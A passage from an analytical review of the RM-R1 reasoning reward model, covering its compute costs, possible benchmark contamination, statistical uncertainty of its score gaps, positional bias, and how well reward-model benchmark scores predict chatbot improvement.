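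Hong and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the long-reasoning model. Its judgements shrank by 44%, to about 1,800 tokens, while its score stayed almost the same at 75.1. On RewardBench, the shorter judgements were slightly more accurate than the long ones. Yet choosing the longest correct chains of reasoning as examples for the first stage of training produced better models than choosing the shortest. Models seem to learn useful habits from long examples, such as checking a first impression, but also a lot of repetition that later training can remove.

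Research on reasoning models in general also gives reason not to treat length as a goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises with length, peaks and then declines. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), the starting model for RM-R1's 7B DeepSeek-distilled version solved 91.1% of math problems when its reasoning was fairly short, but only 24.4% in the tenth of cases where its reasoning was longest. Much of that drop may occur because harder problems take longer and go wrong more often. These results also concern solving problems, not judging answers.

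### The cost of a long judgement

RM-R1 may write thousands of tokens where a scalar model outputs one number, and reinforcement learning for a chatbot requires very many comparisons.

Chen and colleagues accept that their models take more compute to run, and treat efficiency as a separate problem for later work. They also argue that good engineering can avoid most of the delay. In a conventional setup, the chatbot writes a batch of answers in time T1, and the reward model then judges them in time T2 while the chatbot waits. If the chatbot starts its next batch while the reward model is still working, the time per batch falls from T1 + T2 to the longer of T1 and T2. If each step takes ten minutes, that is ten minutes per batch instead of twenty.

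This reply addresses waiting time but not the amount of computation. The reward model still has to generate every token, and the developer needs enough hardware to run both models at once. The chatbot also writes each new batch before it has learned from the previous one, which can make training less efficient.

The benefit also depends on T1 and T2 being similar, which the researchers say is often the case for complex tasks. Pairwise judging makes that harder to achieve. Guo and colleagues used their own reasoning reward model to train a chatbot. They sampled eight answers to each question and made 32 comparisons among them, or four long judgements for every answer. The chatbot improved steadily, but unless each judgement is much shorter than the answers it compares, the reward model will need several times as much computing power as the chatbot to keep up.

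## How far can these benchmark scores be trusted?

RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM on RM-Bench is far too large to be chance, but several of its smaller leads are within the margin of error. There is no clear sign that its training data contained test questions. Reward models that score higher on these benchmarks don't reliably produce better chatbots, and much smaller models have since matched or passed RM-R1's scores.

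### Did RM-R1 train on test questions?

Chen and colleagues mark three Skywork models for possible contamination on RewardBench. Yet three-quarters of RM-R1's own training pairs come from Skywork's dataset.

The known overlap between Skywork's dataset and RewardBench's prompts is a limited concern for RM-R1's scores, because RM-R1 never trained on the subset that contained it. Chen and colleagues used version 0.2 of the dataset, from which Skywork had removed about 5,000 overlapping pairs, all from a subset called magpie_ultra. Chen and colleagues then dropped the rest of that subset, partly because it contained a stray formatting marker and partly because its rejected answers tended to have several turns of conversation and its accepted answers only one.

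Other overlap is possible, and the researchers don't report checking for it. A leak could affect both RewardBench and RM-Bench because they draw on the same pool of prompts, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2*. RM-Bench's math problems come from MATH, a public collection that the Qwen models may have been trained on before they became reward models. If so, RM-R1 would benefit more than a scalar model because it solves each problem before judging the answers.

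Training data can also raise a model's score on a benchmark without containing any of the benchmark's questions. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models from the same starting model, with the same settings, on either Skywork's data or preference data from Tulu, a family of open models. The Skywork version scored 87.1 on RewardBench, against about 79 for the Tulu versions. On RM-Bench it scored 66.1, slightly below their 67. Skywork's data may therefore inflate RM-R1's score on RewardBench, but it probably doesn't explain RM-R1's lead on RM-Bench.

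### Which gaps are larger than chance?

The tables in the RM-R1 paper have no error bars. A standard error gives a rough substitute. It estimates how much a score would typically change if the benchmark had used a different sample of similar questions. For a model that gets a fraction p of n questions right, it is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 91% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.5 points if every pair counted equally. The overall score is the mean of four section scores, and the sections differ in size, which raises the standard error to about 0.6 points.

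RM-Bench scores are noisier because the chat section has only 129 prompts. Each prompt yields nine comparisons, but a model that misses the factual error in one will probably miss it in others. The standard error for chat would be about 1.3 points if the nine comparisons were independent, and nearly 4 points if all nine always had the same result.

The table applies this method to some of RM-R1's main comparisons, using the more cautious assumption. A gap of less than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

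| Comparison | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32B DeepSeek-distilled vs INF-ORM, RM-Bench | +13.0 | 1.9 |
| 32B DeepSeek-distilled vs Gemini 1.5 Pro, RM-Bench chat | +2.6 | 5.5 |
| 32B DeepSeek-distilled vs INF-ORM, RewardBench | −4.2 | 0.8 |
| 32B Instruct vs GPT-4o, RMB | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 32B DeepSeek-distilled vs INF-ORM, three-benchmark average | +2.7 | 0.8 |
| 14B DeepSeek-distilled vs INF-ORM, three-benchmark average | +0.8 | 0.8 |
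| 32B DeepSeek-distilled vs 32B Instruct, three-benchmark average | +0.3 | 0.8 |

The best RM-R1 model's overall lead and its deficit on RewardBench are both larger than chance would likely produce. Chance could explain the 14B model's lead over INF-ORM, the order of the two 32B models, and the 0.6 points that distillation adds on RewardBench.

These estimates probably overstate the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because all the models answered the same ones. But they leave out two other sources of noise. A generative model can reach a different verdict each time it judges a pair, and a second training run would produce a slightly different model.

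### Do other researchers get the same scores?

Differences in evaluation procedure can affect scores as much as chance does. Chen and colleagues reran rival models where they could, and otherwise copied scores from technical reports and leaderboards. The scalar model ArmoRM scores 67.7 on RM-Bench in their table but 69.3 in *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduces a competing reward model, Rubric-ARM, and compares it with all six RM-R1 models. This comparison is the nearest thing to an outside check of RM-R1. Each cell below gives the score from the RM-R1 paper, then the score from the Rubric-ARM paper.

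| RM-R1 model | RewardBench chat | RewardBench chat-hard | RM-Bench chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 7B | 94.1 / 83.0 | 74.6 / 70.0 | 66.6 / 64.2 |
| Instruct, 14B | 93.6 / 73.5 | 80.5 / 79.8 | 75.6 / 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 7B | 88.9 / 85.3 | 66.2 / 67.3 | 64.0 / 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 14B | 91.3 / 90.3 | 79.4 / 78.9 | 71.8 / 71.4 |

The later score is lower in 11 of the 12 cases. Most of the gaps are small, but the Instruct models' scores on easy chat differ by 11 and 20 points, which is too much to be chance. The 14B model does worse on easy chat than on chat-hard, which suggests a problem with the prompt or with extracting the verdicts.

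The table omits the two 32B models because their later scores look like copies of the originals, with the two chat-hard figures swapped. The comparison therefore does not independently check RM-R1's best models.

Even an exact score only measures agreement with a benchmark's labels. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge a sample of RewardBench pairs, and these judges agreed with the labels 74.8% of the time on helpfulness and 72.4% on chat-hard, where INF-ORM scores 91.0. Some of the disagreement is probably human error, especially on chat-hard's trick questions. But the disagreement also means small differences near the top of RewardBench may have little to do with what ordinary users prefer.

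### Does the order of the answers matter?

A judge model that compares two answers may favor one because of its position. Scalar reward models avoid this problem because they score each answer separately. A judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50% on a benchmark with random ordering, but 100% if the better answer always came first.

Chen and colleagues don't describe how they ordered the answers in their tests, although they released their evaluation scripts. They also don't report how often RM-R1's verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

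The omission matters because positional bias is common in language models that act as judges. Qin and colleagues report that their own model outperforms leading generative reward models by 10.2 points on a test of this bias. A developer can also run the judge on every pair in both orders and discard inconsistent verdicts, but this doubles the computation for a judge that already needs a lot of it.

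### Does a higher score produce a better chatbot?

A reward model's main purpose is to train other models, but Chen and colleagues don't train any with RM-R1. Their results are useful to developers only if benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome of such training. The RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench 2 papers all test whether it does.

Liu and colleagues compared the accuracy of four scalar reward models on RM-Bench with the math, code and safety results of four chatbots. Other researchers had trained the chatbots with these reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The correlation was 0.55, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For RewardBench it was 0.21.

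The correlation that the RM-Bench abstract calls strong was computed from only four reward models. The p-value was 0.07, so a correlation at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if there were no real relationship. The researchers also used accuracy on hard comparisons for math and safety but on normal ones for code, because code tends to have a consistent style. This choice could have affected the result.

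Among the same four models, the reward models with higher accuracy on hard chat comparisons produced chatbots that relied less on length and formatting, which is a more encouraging finding for RM-R1.

Zhou and colleagues checked RMB against outside tests without using reinforcement learning. They had each reward model choose the best of five answers, then compared the model's rank on RMB with the quality of its choices on those tests. The correlations were positive, and generally stronger for RMB's best-of-N items than for its pairs. RewardBench's correlations were poor. But the check left out generative reward models like RM-R1, so it provides little evidence about RM-R1.

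In a much larger study, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select among 16 answers to each question. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and their average results on seven tests. So accuracy on a good benchmark helps predict how well a reward model will do at best-of-N selection.

Reinforcement learning gave a much less regular pattern. The researchers trained the same chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different scalar reward models. It scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests beforehand. Four of the 17 runs show how far benchmark scores and training results can diverge:

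| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chatbot after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 76.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 85.9 | 68.4 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork | 87.1 | 66.1 | 58.5 |
| Llama 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 88.9 | 70.1 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the best benchmark scores barely improved the chatbot. Very bad reward models still made it worse, and one that scored 21.9 on RewardBench lowered the chatbot's score to 38.0. But when a Tulu-based reward model was reasonably good and had been trained on similar prompts, the chatbot scored about 60, almost regardless of the reward model's benchmark score.

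Among the accurate reward models, those from a different family than the chatbot did worst. All the RM-R1 models are built on Qwen, so a developer using one to train a Llama chatbot might have the same trouble. This is uncertain because the experiment didn't include generative judges like RM-R1.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason for the weak link between benchmark accuracy and results in reinforcement learning. During training, a reward model scores only the chatbot's current answers to its training prompts. Accuracy on other prompts and other models' answers may not carry over. Most of RM-Bench's answers, for example, come from GPT-4o.

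*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve a chatbot less. The main measure of improvement was another reward model's score, which is a questionable standard, but similar trends appeared when a GPT model compared the answers.

*R-Align* (2026) is more directly relevant because it covers generative reward models. These models' accuracy on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, and had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of the chatbots they trained. A stricter score, which also checks whether the reward model's reasons are sound, had a correlation of 0.95. RM-R1 could therefore score well on accuracy despite faulty reasoning like that in the sickle-cell example.

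There is one direct test of RM-R1 as a reward model for training, reported in the Rubric-ARM paper. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and RM-R1 raised its average score over three benchmarks from 46.8 to 52.3. Using Rubric-ARM's own reward model instead raised it to 55.4. RM-R1 can therefore improve a chatbot, which its benchmark scores alone could not establish.

About four-fifths of that gain came from AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's. The chatbot's raw win rate rose by 19.7 points, but only by 6.5 after a correction for length, so much of the improvement may come from longer answers. The chatbot trained with Rubric-ARM showed the same pattern.

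### RM-R1 on newer tests

RewardBench 2, published in June 2025, is harder than the original. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and in most sections the reward model must pick one correct answer out of four. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. INF-ORM, for example, falls from 95.1 to 76.5. Part of the drop comes from the format, since random guessing gets 25% with four options instead of 50% with two.

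RM-R1 does not appear in Malik and colleagues' table of top models. The Rubric-ARM paper reports RM-R1's scores on two of the six sections, precise instruction following and focus. Precise instruction following tests whether a judge can detect that an answer breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", and focus tests whether it can detect answers that go off topic.

| Model | Precise instruction following | Focus |
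|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled, 32B | 36.9 | 79.2 |
| RM-R1, Instruct, 32B | 33.1 | 84.2 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled, 14B | 30.6 | 79.0 |
| RM-R1, Instruct, 14B | 23.8 | 84.6 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled, 7B | 13.8 | 55.4 |
| RM-R1, Instruct, 7B | 20.6 | 76.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 41.9 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 80.5 |

The INF-ORM and Gemini scores come from Malik and colleagues. INF-ORM beats every RM-R1 model in both RewardBench 2 sections, although in instruction following its lead over the best of them is small enough to be due to chance. Neither section tests math, RM-R1's main strength, so these results can't show how RM-R1 would rank on the benchmark overall.

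The commercial models in the RM-R1 paper date from 2024, and their successors are better judges. Rubric-ARM reports an average across ten tests of chat and instruction following of 78.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model from 2025, and 74.0 for the best RM-R1 model. Gemini's lead is largest on tests of following precise instructions. RM-R1 is ahead on some other tests, including HelpSteer3, where it scores 75.6 to Gemini's 70.6. Google and its competitors have since released stronger models, so the gap is probably wider now.

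### Newer models on the original benchmarks

RM-R1 held its lead on RM-Bench for only a few months. *Think Twice* (October 2025) described RM-R1's 32B DeepSeek-distilled model as the strongest earlier system on that benchmark and introduced BR-RM, a rival that examines each pair in two rounds. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists an 8B version of BR-RM alongside its own model, which writes a short set of criteria and then judges by them.

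| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB, pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled, 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 77.7 |
| RM-R1, Instruct, 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| BR-RM, 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 79.6 |
| CDRRM, 14B | 92.8 | 87.6 | 84.4 |

The last column omits RMB's harder best-of-N items, so averages of these rows can't be compared with RM-R1's 81.5. CDRRM also uses two 14B models, one to write the criteria and another to judge, so it is larger than its label suggests.

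Qin and colleagues give full RMB scores, so their results can be compared directly with RM-R1's. Their 8B model, ReflectRM, averages 81.7 across the three benchmarks, the same as RM-R1's best model, which is four times as large. ReflectRM uses more computation per pair than RM-R1, because it writes eight judgements and then compares the one with the highest confidence with each of the other seven. Qin and colleagues also list a 3B model, GRAM-R², that scores 84.6 on RM-Bench.

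Much of this progress comes from better starting models. In the same table, Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no added training as a judge, scores 85.0 on RewardBench, 78.5 on RM-Bench and 73.9 on RMB. Its average of 79.1 is higher than the 77.8 average of RM-R1's 14B Instruct model, which is built on the previous generation of Qwen.
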